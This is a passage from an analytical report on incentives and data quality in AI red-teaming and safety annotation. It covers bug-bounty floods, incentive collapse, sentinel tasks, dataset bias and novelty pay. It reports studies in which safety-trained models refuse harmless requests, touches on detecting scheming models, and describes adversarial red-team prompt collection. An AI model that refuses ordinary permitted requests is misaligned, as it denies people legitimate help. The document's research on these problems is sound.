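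Stenberg's later figures imply that there were between two and two and a half times as many reports in 2025 as in 2024. If the number of real vulnerabilities had stayed the same, their share would have fallen to between 6 and 7.5 per cent. It fell below 5 per cent, which suggests that people were also finding fewer real vulnerabilities. Stenberg thinks people may have already found the easy ones in the bounty's first five years.

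He tried requiring people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning them didn't work well either, because they could open new accounts. The project stopped offering rewards at the end of January 2026.

### Was the money to blame?

curl also changed where people sent their reports. It moved from HackerOne, a platform for bug bounties, to GitHub, where it hosts its code, and then moved back a month later without restoring the rewards.

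| Period | Rewards | Where people reported | Volume | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | Less than half the 2025 rate | Above 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | Two to four reports a week | Below 5% |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | Much lower by the end of the month | Not published |
| April 2026 | No | HackerOne | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

Stenberg suspected that money was a big part of the problem, but a bounty evidently isn't enough to cause a surge in reports, and a project can have a surge without one. Ruby, Node and Rails, three other open-source projects, also paid bounties, but HackerOne's figures show that reports to programmes like theirs stayed flat or fell slightly over the year in which curl's rose sharply. Stenberg doesn't know why curl fared worse than the other paid programmes. At his talk, someone from a project that had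 never had a bounty reported a 600 per cent increase.

The fall in February could have come from either change. Stenberg wondered whether people had lost interest or hadn't worked out where to send their reports. The return to HackerOne may then have helped volume recover, but it can't explain why volume reached twice the 2025 rate, since curl had used the same platform in 2025, and removing the money can't explain that either.

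Better AI tools are a more likely explanation. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), also by Stenberg, almost every report now involved AI, and most were of very high quality. He informally asked other developers whether they saw the same trend, and people from more than two dozen projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox, said yes.

The reason quality recovered is less clear. Some paid programmes were still receiving many junk reports in the spring of 2026. According to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, submissions to Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most were false or low-quality. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended its rewards because of illegitimate AI reports, according to heise online's *Due to AI*.

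Those cases suggest that ending the rewards helped curl by driving away people who were guessing for money. The cases are weak evidence, because the programmes covered different software and may have judged reports differently. The tools improved within weeks of curl's decision, so its own figures can't show how much of the recovery would have happened anyway.

Other bounties ended for a different reason. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that had paid curl's rewards, stopped accepting submissions on 27 March. HackerOne's notice cites the growth of AI-assisted discovery and the balance between finding flaws and being able to fix them. Node.js lost its rewards as a result, and its *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* makes clear that the project did not choose this.

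### Good reports can still overwhelm the buyer

Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that invented reports to curl had practically disappeared by October 2026. But at one point that month the team was receiving about ten reports a day, even though it still offered no money for them. Even at only two hours each, these would take twenty hours of work a day. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) announced that people should report less serious flaws publicly, partly so that outsiders could help assess them.

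The following month, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from Anthropic's AI scanning service, which it had asked to join. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the team confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described.

A buyer who paid for any real bug would have accepted 41 of the 45, while a buyer who paid only for vulnerabilities would have accepted five. The gap arose because the service labelled bugs as vulnerabilities too readily and curl had recently become stricter about the difference, not because anyone was exaggerating to earn a bounty. A red-team buyer faces a similar problem when a model breaks a rule but does no real harm. AI can produce many such cases with little effort, and someone still has to decide which of them matter.

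AI can also make contributors less independent. Stenberg noticed that curl was getting very detailed duplicates because several people were running the same tools. In the earlier example, nine independent searchers, each with a 25 per cent chance of finding the harder failure, had a combined chance of 92 per cent. If they all run the same tool and get the same result, their combined chance is only 25 per cent, and when the tool succeeds the buyer has nine copies to check.

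The same thing may happen with writing. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had paid crowds for free text said they had seen AI-generated responses, and about a third of those had noticed strong similarities between different workers' answers. Two red-teamers who ask the same chatbot for a new attack might unknowingly submit the same one, such as the locksmith's bedtime story.

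### Incentive collapse

Buyers sometimes provide the AI themselves, and the annotator must correct its suggested answers when they are wrong. As the AI improves, the annotator has less reason to check the answers. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described this problem in 2025, and Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains it plainly. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) extends the result to a wide range of payment rules.

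Suppose the AI's suggestion is wrong with probability *p*. The annotator chooses an effort level *e* from 0 to 1 and catches that share of the AI's mistakes. This effort costs the annotator *e*²/2 dollars per task, so catching half the mistakes costs 12.5 cents and catching all of them costs 50 cents.

The final answer is wrong only if the AI makes a mistake and the annotator misses it, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *e*). If the buyer pays *R* for each correct answer, the annotator's expected profit is

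*R*(1 − *p*(1 − *e*)) − *e*²/2

A little more effort adds *Rp* to expected pay and *e* to the cost. The annotator stops where the two are equal, so

*e* = *Rp*

If the buyer pays $5 and the AI is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the annotator catches half of its mistakes. If the AI improves until it is wrong only 1 per cent of the time and the pay stays the same, the annotator catches just one mistake in twenty. To keep *e* at 0.5, the buyer has to raise *R* as *p* falls:

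| AI error rate | Pay per correct answer | Expected pay per task | Errors left after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | $4.75 | 5% |
| 1% | $50 | $49.75 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | $500 | $499.75 | 0.05% |

In each row, the buyer pays for effort that costs the annotator 12.5 cents. The annotator earns most of the money for answers the AI got right. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the annotator corrects one mistake in every 200 tasks, and each correction costs the buyer $9,950.

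The model assumes that pay can't be negative. A $50 fine for each wrong answer would motivate the same effort, and an annotator who made that effort would lose only 25 cents per task on average. But few people would accept a job in which one missed mistake cost them $50.

Yin, Su and Li prove that more complicated rules based on accuracy, including golden questions and payment for agreement, don't avoid the problem. Under these rules, the lowest possible pay may rise only with the logarithm of 1/*p*, but it still rises without limit as *p* approaches zero. An ordinary golden question gives contributors little reason to check the AI's suggestion, because copying it gives the right answer 99 per cent of the time.

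Their proof assumes that the buyer uses one payment rule however good the AI becomes. A buyer who redesigns the rule for each new AI can do better. At an error rate of 1 per cent, a bonus of about $82 for getting all 100 golden questions right would also make 0.5 the annotator's best level of effort. If the batch contained only those questions, this would cost about 50 cents per task instead of $50. But at that effort the annotator would still miss the bonus 39 per cent of the time. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the buyer would need about 1,000 golden questions to keep the cost per task that low.

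There is some evidence that people make less effort when they see a confident AI prediction (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*). The best policy in that study was to let the AI decide those cases alone and give people the uncertain ones. This saves money, but nobody checks the AI's confident predictions for mistakes.

### Sentinel tasks

Yin, Su and Li propose mixing in sentinel tasks, in which the AI's suggestion is deliberately wrong, and paying a bonus to annotators who correct it. The scheme assumes that annotators can't tell these tasks from the others.

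If a share *ρ* of tasks are sentinels and the bonus is *b*, an annotator expects to earn *ρbe* in bonuses per task. Subtracting the cost of effort, *e*²/2, gives a best effort of

*e* = *ρb*

With sentinels in 5 per cent of tasks and a bonus of $10, the annotator chooses an effort of 0.5. They correct half of the sentinels, so the expected bonus is 0.05 × $10 × 0.5, or 25 cents per task. The AI's error rate doesn't appear in the formula, so the buyer pays the same 25 cents whether the AI is wrong 10 per cent of the time or 0.1 per cent.

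The buyer must also pay to create the sentinels, and learns nothing new from the answers to them. Using fewer sentinels with a larger bonus would waste less work. Putting sentinels in 1 per cent of tasks with a $50 bonus produces the same effort at the same expected cost, as long as annotators don't mind their pay depending more on luck.

Sentinels don't make it more worthwhile to look for rare mistakes. The buyer in this example pays $50 in bonuses for each real mistake corrected when the AI is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and $500 when it is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time. If a wrong label does less harm than the bonuses cost, the buyer would do better to accept the AI's answers unchecked.

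Yin, Su and Li tested their full method, which also chooses which items to label, on existing survey and protein data. It cost 70 to 80 per cent less than the alternatives for equally precise results. But they simulated the annotators using the theory's own effort formula, so the experiments did not test whether real people would respond to sentinels in this way.

### Recognising a sentinel

Annotators will put more effort into tasks they suspect are sentinels. Their effort on an ordinary task depends on how likely they think it is to be a sentinel. If they put that likelihood at 4 per cent instead of 5, their effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the scheme still works fairly well.

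If annotators can spot every sentinel before doing any checking, they put full effort into sentinels and none into ordinary tasks. They then collect the $10 for every sentinel, so the buyer's expected cost doubles to 50 cents per task, and none of the AI's real mistakes are caught.

Yin, Su and Li suggest reusing AI mistakes that annotators have already corrected. These look natural because they are real, but the buyer needs a stock of them. Altering a good suggestion is easier on a large scale, although a clumsy change can reveal that the error was planted.

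This is harder with preference data, because the buyer needs sentinels with a clear right answer, while a good AI's real mistakes tend to be on close calls. Annotators may become suspicious if the assistant recommends an obviously dangerous answer about vitamins. Even if they don't, they may learn to look only for glaring mistakes, which takes less effort than weighing two good answers.

### When contributors bring their own AI

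The buyer can alter only its own AI's suggestions, but an annotator can paste the task into another chatbot and use that answer instead. If the other chatbot is right 99 per cent of the time, the annotator will correct nearly every sentinel with almost no effort and earn about 50 cents per task in bonuses.

The buyer gets something for this money, because a second AI may catch some of the first one's mistakes. But the buyer could have run the second AI itself, probably for much less. If the two AIs make the same mistakes, the buyer gains almost nothing.

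Yin, Su and Li suggest that a buyer who doesn't control the AI could add tasks that the AI is known to get wrong. They consider this less satisfactory because it changes the mix of tasks. The buyer also has to guess which AI people are using and find new examples as models improve, so it needs a supply of rare failures to check the people it is paying to find mistakes.

Whether any of this matters depends on what the buyer wants. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about security puzzle contests in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*. The organisers of one university contest had told them that it needed no rules on AI because AI wasn't much help. Afterwards, they ran an AI agent on the puzzles, and it solved twenty in under ten minutes. They argue that organisers need to decide what a contest is for before they can sensibly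 decide whether to allow AI.

A red-teaming contest exists to find weaknesses, so an attack is just as useful if an AI wrote it, as long as it is new and the buyer couldn't easily have produced it with the same tool. But when preference data is meant to record what people think, a verdict copied from a chatbot can't help the buyer learn where people and chatbots disagree, even if it matches the answer most people would have given.

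## What does gamed data do to the trained model?

A verdict copied from a chatbot and a fortieth locksmith story both waste the buyer's money. They may also change how the trained model behaves. A model learns from the mix of items in its training data, and contributors who produce whatever pays best can make that mix differ from the inputs the model will receive in use.

### Reweighting and its limits

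Suppose a buyer expects three kinds of attack on its chatbot. Contributors discover that prompts written as stories pass the check most easily, so the 1,000 prompts they submit include too many stories to match the mix of attacks the buyer expects.

| Kind of attack | Share in use, *p* | Share in the collection, *q* | Weight, *p*/*q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests told as stories | 20% | 90% | 0.22 |
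| Requests in less common languages | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| Instructions hidden in documents | 40% | 0% | None possible |

Statisticians call this mismatch distribution shift. The standard remedy is reweighting, which makes each item count *p*/*q* times in training. Each story then counts as about a fifth of an item and each prompt in a less common language counts as four items, which puts those two kinds in the right proportion to each other.

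Reweighting reduces the effective size of the collection, because 100 of the 1,000 prompts now carry two-thirds of the total weight. If *w* is the weight of each item, the collection is equivalent to about (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*² evenly weighted items, which here is 219. The hidden instructions, which are 40 per cent of the attacks, are still missing, because the collection contains no such prompts to weight more heavily.

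The buyer also has to know *p*, which means predicting what attackers will do. And the right response to a prompt has to be the same in the collection as in use. A question about drug doses, for example, might deserve a full answer in a hospital's software but a cautious one in a public chatbot. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* that researchers usually make this assumption without stating it, and that it often fails.

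A model might still resist hidden instructions if what it learned from the stories carries over. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured this kind of transfer in classifiers that detect malicious prompts, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. Each classifier's score was how often it rated a random malicious prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one. The score was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, and 0.912 when they came from a dataset left out of training. One of the datasets came from a prompt-injection challenge, and a classifier trained without it caught 71 per cent of its attacks.

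The classifiers may have relied partly on each dataset's style, because another classifier correctly identified which dataset a prompt came from 97 per cent of the time. Fomin tried seven standard fixes, including several kinds of reweighting, and none closed the gap.

### What a hundred similar prompts are worth

A collection can have the right proportions and still contain less information than its size suggests, because prompts by the same person tend to be alike. Suppose a buyer wants to estimate how often a model gives in to attacks, and has *n* prompts in groups of *m*, one group per contributor. If the results within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, the estimate is about as precise as one from

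*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent prompts. With 10,000 prompts in groups of 100 and a correlation of 0.2, that is 10,000/20.8, or about 480.

| Contributors | Prompts from each | Total prompts | Equivalent independent prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 480 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 498 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 3,571 |

Buying ten times as many prompts from the same 100 people adds almost nothing. The effective total can't exceed 100/0.2, or 500, however much they write, because extra prompts only measure each person's habits more precisely. In real collections, a few people supply most of the items, and the most prolific each write far more than 100 prompts.

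The formula is for estimating averages, which isn't the same as training a model. A hundred rewordings of one attack may teach a model to recognise the attack in any wording, which would make them worth more than the formula implies. They could also be worth less, if the model learns the writer's habits instead of the task.

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, found signs of this in datasets that crowdworkers had written for training language models. One of them, OpenBookQA, had 5,457 science questions by 84 people, one of whom wrote 24 per cent of them. BERT, a leading language model at the time, learned to recognise that person's questions fairly reliably. When the researchers included the writer's identity with each question, the model's accuracy rose from 52.2 to 56.4 per cent.

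They then trained the model without any questions from a group of five people and tested it on those people's questions. They did this with five different groups. Accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on the same number of randomly selected questions.

Geva and colleagues tested whether some people simply wrote harder questions. For each of the most prolific writers in turn, they moved between 10 and 30 per cent of that person's questions into the training data. Accuracy on the rest of the person's questions rose by 10 to 20 points, so the main problem had been that the model was unfamiliar with the writer. They saw the same rise in a second dataset but hardly any in a third, which had over 400,000 examples and depended less on a few people.

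These writers didn't need to be gaming anything for this to happen. If the same people write the training data and the test, the model will also look better to the buyer than it is. Geva and colleagues recommend using different people for each.

### Training on questions written to fool a model

Kaushik and colleagues came close to testing how a bonus affects a trained model. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions about short Wikipedia passages, either in the ordinary way or while trying to fool a model that answered each question as they wrote it. Everyone earned 75 cents for five questions. Those trying to fool the model earned another 15 cents each time it gave a wrong answer, so they could double their pay.

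The bonus group, who were trying to fool BERT, wrote fewer questions beginning with "when", probably because they had noticed that BERT was good at dates. In samples of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary ones began with "when", compared with 103 of the bonus group's and 50 of those that fooled BERT. A few workers ignored an instruction not to ask about the passage itself, and one asked for the largest number in the text minus one. Reviewers removed most such questions, but some stayed in the data.

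The researchers then trained several models on equal numbers of questions of each type. The table shows the percentage of questions that one of the models, RoBERTa, answered exactly right.

| Test | Ordinary questions | Random selection from the bonus group | Only questions that fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles (NewsQA) | 44.0 | 39.5 | 33.8 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 47.0 | 43.3 | 37.0 |
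| Wikipedia (SQuAD) | 66.4 | 65.4 | 60.0 |
| Questions that others wrote to fool RoBERTa | 12.8 | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| Reasoning questions written to fool a model (DROP) | 24.4 | 38.1 | 34.1 |

Training on the bonus group's questions improved results on tests of the same adversarial kind and usually worsened them on other tests. On the first three tests, keeping only the successful questions did more harm than the change in what people wrote. A buyer who pays for and trains on only the red-team prompts that work may therefore do worse than one who also keeps the failed attempts.

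No published study seems to follow safety data from a payment rule to the behaviour of the trained model. This experiment covers every step, but with question-answering data, and it changed the task as well as the pay. Workers in the bonus group could see a model's answers and were told to fool it, so they might have written much the same questions without the 15-cent bonus.

A single round of collection may also make adversarial data look worse than it is. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran twenty rounds. Workers read one of ten passages and wrote sentences that either followed from it or didn't. One group worked without a model, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool one that the researchers retrained after every round. The second and third groups earned a bonus for each sentence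 that fooled the model, if other workers agreed on the right answer.

For the first four rounds, the ordinary sentences produced the best model. By the twentieth round, the model trained on the third group's sentences made 26 per cent fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary sentences, on a test that experts had written without trying to fool a model. The third group's model reached 84.4 per cent accuracy, while people averaged 93.2 per cent. Each adversarial sentence cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues consider the adversarial sentences better value.

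The third group's sentences were also the most varied, and those written against the unchanging model were the least varied, though the differences were small. Retraining the model presumably stopped old tricks from earning the bonus, whereas a trick that fooled the unchanging model could keep working for all twenty rounds. The improvement didn't extend to tests based on other passages, where all the models did about equally well.

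### Refusing harmless requests

A model trained to refuse red-team prompts can also learn to refuse harmless requests that share features with them. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, took harmful training prompts and removed only the harmful part. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became a request for help getting documents out of one legally and securely. Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 without safeguards refused about 4 per cent of these harmless versions. After training only on harmful prompts and refusals, it refused all of them. Adding ordinary harmless requests to the training, with 80 per cent of the weight, reduced this to 71 per cent.

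The less a harmless request resembled the training prompt, the less often the model refused it. The refusal rate fell from 71 to 45 per cent for vaguer versions of the same requests, such as how to obtain documents safely from an office. A model trained to refuse 900 locksmith stories might well start refusing bedtime stories, or questions from people locked out of their own homes.

The remedy was to train on harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues compared 248 of these with about 22,000 general-purpose requests.

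| Test | Before safety training | With 22,000 general requests | With 248 matched requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Everyday requests refused | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Harmless requests that look harmful refused | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Harmful requests answered | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The matched requests made the model much more useful, but it also answered more harmful requests. Software counted the refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so the percentages are approximate.

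Repetition in the answers may add to the problem. Developers are partly responsible for it, because they often pair varied prompts with nearly identical refusals. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, report that false refusals, meaning refusals of harmless requests, rose from 63 to 84 per cent as the share of safety examples in the training data rose from zero to 40 per cent. The 63 per cent rate is oddly high for a model trained without safety examples, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

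Crowdworkers can also produce poor training data by doing exactly what the buyer asked. Anthropic's 2022 Helpful and Harmless dataset records which of two answers to a red-team prompt crowdworkers considered less harmful. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the conversations that workers had preferred. The model refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful in only 12 per cent of them. In 44.5 per cent, its answer was harmless only because it wasn't a sensible one, and in the other 44 per cent, its answer was harmful but less so than the alternative.

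The researchers trained GPT-2 large, an older model with no previous safety training, on the whole dataset. The model refused 61 per cent of unsafe prompts, compared with almost none when trained only on the part about helpfulness. It also refused 34 per cent of safe prompts, up from 0.1 per cent. A fifth of its answers contained the word "sorry", often in a statement that it hadn't understood the question.

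Refusals also depended on who a prompt mentioned. The model refused 92 per cent of safe questions about discrimination that mentioned African Americans and 20 per cent of those that mentioned older people. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the red-team part of the dataset than in the helpful part. After every prompt containing one of fifty such identity terms was removed, refusals of safe prompts fell from 34 to 23 per cent, but a second model showed no improvement. Chehbouni and colleagues didn't vary how workers were paid, and Anthropic had deliberately left "harmful" undefined to get varied prompts, so the cause may be the instructions and the early model's poor answers rather than how workers were paid.

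Adding more of the same data doesn't reliably help. *DataRx* (2026), an experiment on keeping models safe while training them for other tasks, reports that larger shares of safety data generally made models refuse more harmless requests. When the examples came from BeaverTails, the dataset one practitioner had found very repetitive, larger shares also made the models less safe. *DataRx* suggests that noisy examples caused this, and that narrow coverage caused a similar but less consistent result with a second dataset. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

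A small, well-chosen set of safety examples can reduce harmfulness more than a random set of the same size. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) compares 150 safety examples picked at random with 150 picked to cover many categories and contain clear refusals. The average harmfulness score was 2.37 with no safety examples, 1.48 with the random ones and 1.19 with the chosen ones. The selection used both criteria, so the improvement can't be attributed to variety alone.

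### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Wrong preference labels do different kinds of damage depending on whether the mistakes have a pattern. Suppose careful annotators pick the better of two answers 80 per cent of the time, but 40 per cent of judgments come from people who don't read the answers. If those people click at random, the better answer still gets 68 per cent of the votes. If they always pick the longer answer, a better but shorter answer gets only 48 per cent.

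The table gives the chance that most of the votes go to the better answer when it is the shorter one.

| Judgments of similar pairs | Careless people click at random | Careless people pick the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 97% | 42% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 34% |
| 1,001 | Practically certain | 10% |

With random clicking, the buyer needs nearly four times as many judgments to be equally sure of the answer. With the length rule, more data makes a reward model more confident in the wrong answer.

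A buyer who checks only overall accuracy would nevertheless prefer annotators who pick by length to those who click at random. When the longer answer is better, the length rule raises that answer's share of the votes to 88 per cent. If longer answers are better in 70 per cent of pairs, 76 per cent of all judgments will be right under the length rule, compared with 68 per cent under random clicking.

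A pattern in training data can still affect a model when the dataset is larger. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares models trained on refusal statements with models trained only on the reasons for refusing. The first group refused more harmless requests, and this remained true as the safety data grew from 256 examples to 2,048.

Real errors often fall between the two extremes. *CleanRM* (2026) points out that annotators rarely make mistakes when one answer plainly ignores the instructions, but make many when the answers are close. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39 per cent of the pairs in the Helpful and Harmless dataset have noisy labels. Sensible people must disagree on some of those pairs, so the figure is not a measure of carelessness.

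The next stage of training can make any remaining errors worse. If the reward model scores longer answers higher, the chatbot's answers get longer whether or not that helps the user. Random errors matter too, because a chatbot that tries many answers will tend to settle on some that the reward model has overrated by chance.

### Repairing the data

Buyers can remove some of the bad labels before training. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared thirteen ways of cleaning preference data by training the same model on each cleaned dataset. In one of the most successful, six existing reward models vote on every pair, and the buyer deletes the pair if most of them disagree with the recorded choice. The buyer could instead reverse the recorded choice. A separate reward model scored the results.

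| Dataset | No cleaning | Delete disputed pairs | Reverse disputed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Deleting disputed pairs helped on all four datasets, while reversing their labels made three of them worse. The reward models sometimes dispute a pair that was labeled correctly. Deleting that pair loses only one good example, but reversing it adds a wrong label to the training data.

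Cleaning can also backfire. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the only one of the four datasets specifically about safety, Yeh and Li got a score of just 3.27 when they deleted only the pairs that all six reward models disputed. This is a milder version of the best method, and it is unclear why it should do so much damage. The voting models and the scoring model may also share a bias towards long answers. If so, the vote would delete honest judgments in favour of short answers, and the score would go up.

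A safety classifier can serve the same purpose as the vote. *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (2025) describes removing from PKU-SafeRLHF a small number of pairs in which the classifier rated the preferred answer as clearly less safe than the rejected one. The trained model became significantly safer, but its balance between safety and helpfulness did not necessarily improve.

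*CleanRM* proposes correcting the reward model with a few labels that the buyer trusts. This could work well against a shortcut that labellers share. In the example above, if the shorter answer was better in 50 pairs, experts would pick it about 40 times and the crowd about 24 times. The buyer would have to include enough of these pairs, which requires already suspecting that length affects the crowd's labels.

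Repetition is easier to remove. *STAR-1* (2025), a small safety dataset, began with 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources and had 40,961 left after duplicates and near-duplicates were deleted. Removing exact copies probably does little harm. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), one pass through a body of safety text produced most of the effect of repeating the text until it was more than twice as long.

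Near-duplicates can share a pattern that a filter for similar wording misses. In synthetic safety datasets, harmful examples are often commands while harmless ones are questions, so a model can learn to judge the grammar instead of the harm. *SEA-Guard* (2026), which presents a safety classifier for Southeast Asian languages, removed every example that a very simple program could classify confidently from its words, ignoring their order. This cut each language's data from 1 million examples to 870,000.

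These methods all work with data that contributors have already submitted. The buyer needs new data to cover a missing kind of failure, and even new data may not protect against failures nobody has thought of. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tests classifiers on kinds of failure that were absent from their training data. Training on a wider variety of other failures consistently helped the classifiers detect scheming, in which a model hides what it is really trying to do. For some other kinds of failure, it made no difference or made detection worse.

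## Does paying for novelty or coverage reduce duplication?

A buyer that filters repetitive items out of a finished dataset has already paid for them. It would be better to discourage contributors from writing them. The buyer could pay more for items that differ from those it already has, or tell each contributor which kind of failure to look for.

### Two experiments on paying for novelty

Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025) tested paying for novelty in *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*, with 521 people from Prolific in April 2025 and another 554 in July. Participants tried to get a chatbot to write harassing messages. The chatbot used Mistral-7B-Instruct, an older model with loose safeguards, so that ordinary people had some chance of succeeding. Each person held three conversations and could type whatever they liked.

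Two programs scored each reply immediately. An OpenAI moderation tool rated how harassing it was, from 0 to 1. The other program scored novelty by turning the reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measuring the distance to the nearest earlier reply in the same experimental group. A reply's novelty score was close to 0 if someone had already gotten a very similar one. Earlier replies from the same conversation didn't count, so people could refine an attack without lowering their novelty score.

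The researchers randomly assigned people to a control group or a treatment group, and everyone earned a bonus for their best reply in each conversation. If *h* is the harassment score, *n* is the novelty score and *b* is a fixed sum, the bonuses were:

| Group | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Control | *b* · *h* | *b* · *h* |
| Treatment | *b* · *h* · *n* | *b* · *h* · (1 + *n*) |

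Only the treatment group saw the novelty scores. In the first experiment, they could earn no more than the control group for the same level of harassment. In the second, novelty scores ranged from 1 to 2, so they earned at least as much as the control group. The researchers wanted to tell whether lower pay had caused a poor result.

The researchers had predicted that the treatment group would do better on novelty-weighted harm (*h* multiplied by *n*), but it did worse both times. The full figures are in a later version of the study, a chapter of Walter's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (2026).

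| Average score | First experiment, control | First experiment, treatment | Second experiment, control | Second experiment, treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |
| Novelty-weighted harm | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |

Novelty-weighted harm was 22 per cent lower with novelty pay in the first experiment and 19 per cent lower in the second. Novelty hardly changed, so nearly all of the drop came from replies being less harassing.

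The p-values for novelty-weighted harm are 0.025 and 0.037, but these are from one-sided tests for an effect opposite to the one the researchers predicted. Two-sided tests, which are more appropriate for an unexpected result, give 0.050 and 0.074. The fall in harassment is clearer, with two-sided p-values of 0.005 and 0.016. The experiments are good evidence that this kind of novelty pay didn't help, and somewhat weaker evidence that it made the overall result worse.

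The 2025 draft is unfinished. It contains notes for missing tables and twice mentions "over 200 participants", although the two experiments had 1,075. It also reports that the two groups sent similar numbers of messages in both experiments. The dissertation corrects this for the first experiment, where the treatment group sent 8.5 messages per conversation and the control group 9.3. Lower effort may therefore explain part of the first result. In the second experiment, the numbers were almost the same.

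Walter thinks people struggled to pursue two goals at once. When the two groups used the same type of attack, the treatment group generally got replies that were less harassing. It also had more replies with almost no harassment. Once the researchers excluded replies that scored below 0.5 for harassment, average novelty was higher in the treatment group (0.425 versus 0.406 in the first experiment and 0.419 versus 0.403 in the second). They tried four cut-offs in each experiment, and the difference was statistically significant in seven of the eight comparisons.

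This is encouraging, but excluding weak replies undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. If novelty pay made less skilled participants fail more often, the remaining replies will come from a more skilled group.

Novelty pay also made people's prompts slightly more varied. The average distance between a prompt and the centre of its group's prompts rose from 0.921 to 0.924 in the first experiment and from 0.924 to 0.925 in the second. The replies did not become consistently more varied, so a buyer looking for new failures would have gained very little from the more varied prompts.

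The experiments also can't show how novelty pay affects someone who wants to submit the same story many times, because each person could earn only three bonuses. They mostly tested whether different people would avoid one another's discoveries. The treatment group both saw the novelty score and earned money for it, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the information from the effect of the pay.

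### How the scale changes the incentive

Suppose a participant can raise a reply's novelty from 0.3 to 0.4. In the first experiment, that adds 33 per cent to the bonus. In the second, the multiplier rises from 1.3 to 1.4, which adds about 8 per cent. The change would still increase the bonus if harassment fell by less than 25 per cent in the first experiment, or by less than about 7 per cent in the second.

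The second experiment raised the treatment group's pay but also made novelty much less important relative to harassment, so it is hard to treat the two experiments as the same incentive at two levels of pay. The researchers could have kept the scale from 0 to 1 and multiplied the treatment group's bonus by about 2.7. At an average novelty of 0.37, this would have roughly equalised pay without changing the trade-off between novelty and harassment.

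The scale also explains an apparent success. Rehse and colleagues report that paying for novelty bought more novelty-weighted harm "per euro" in the first experiment but not in the second (they paid participants in pounds). Excluding base pay, the treatment group in the first experiment earned *bhn* for producing *hn*, so if *b* is £1, each pound of bonus buys exactly one unit of novelty-weighted harm, however well people do.

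The control group earned *bh* for the same output, so a pound bought about *n* units, or 0.37. In the second experiment, a pound bought *n*/(1 + *n*) units, or about 0.26, from the treatment group and about 0.35 from the control group. The formulas would have produced this pattern even if nobody had changed their behaviour. Walter therefore calls the gain in the first experiment an artefact of how the bonus worked.

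### Gaming a novelty score

The buyer wants to find different weaknesses, but a novelty score of this kind measures only how much the replies differ. In an example from Rehse and colleagues, a message about sport scores highly if all the earlier ones were about politics. Someone who has found a way to get insults about politicians could therefore ask for insults about goalkeepers and earn the bonus again for the same weakness. Odd wording or an unusual format might also earn it, since the numbers that represent a text reflect its style as well as its meaning.

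The experiments contain a sign of this problem. Walter used a language model to sort the conversations by method of attack. Average harassment differed by a factor of about three between methods, but average novelty stayed between 0.33 and 0.43 for every method, so the novelty score gave people little reason to try a new one.

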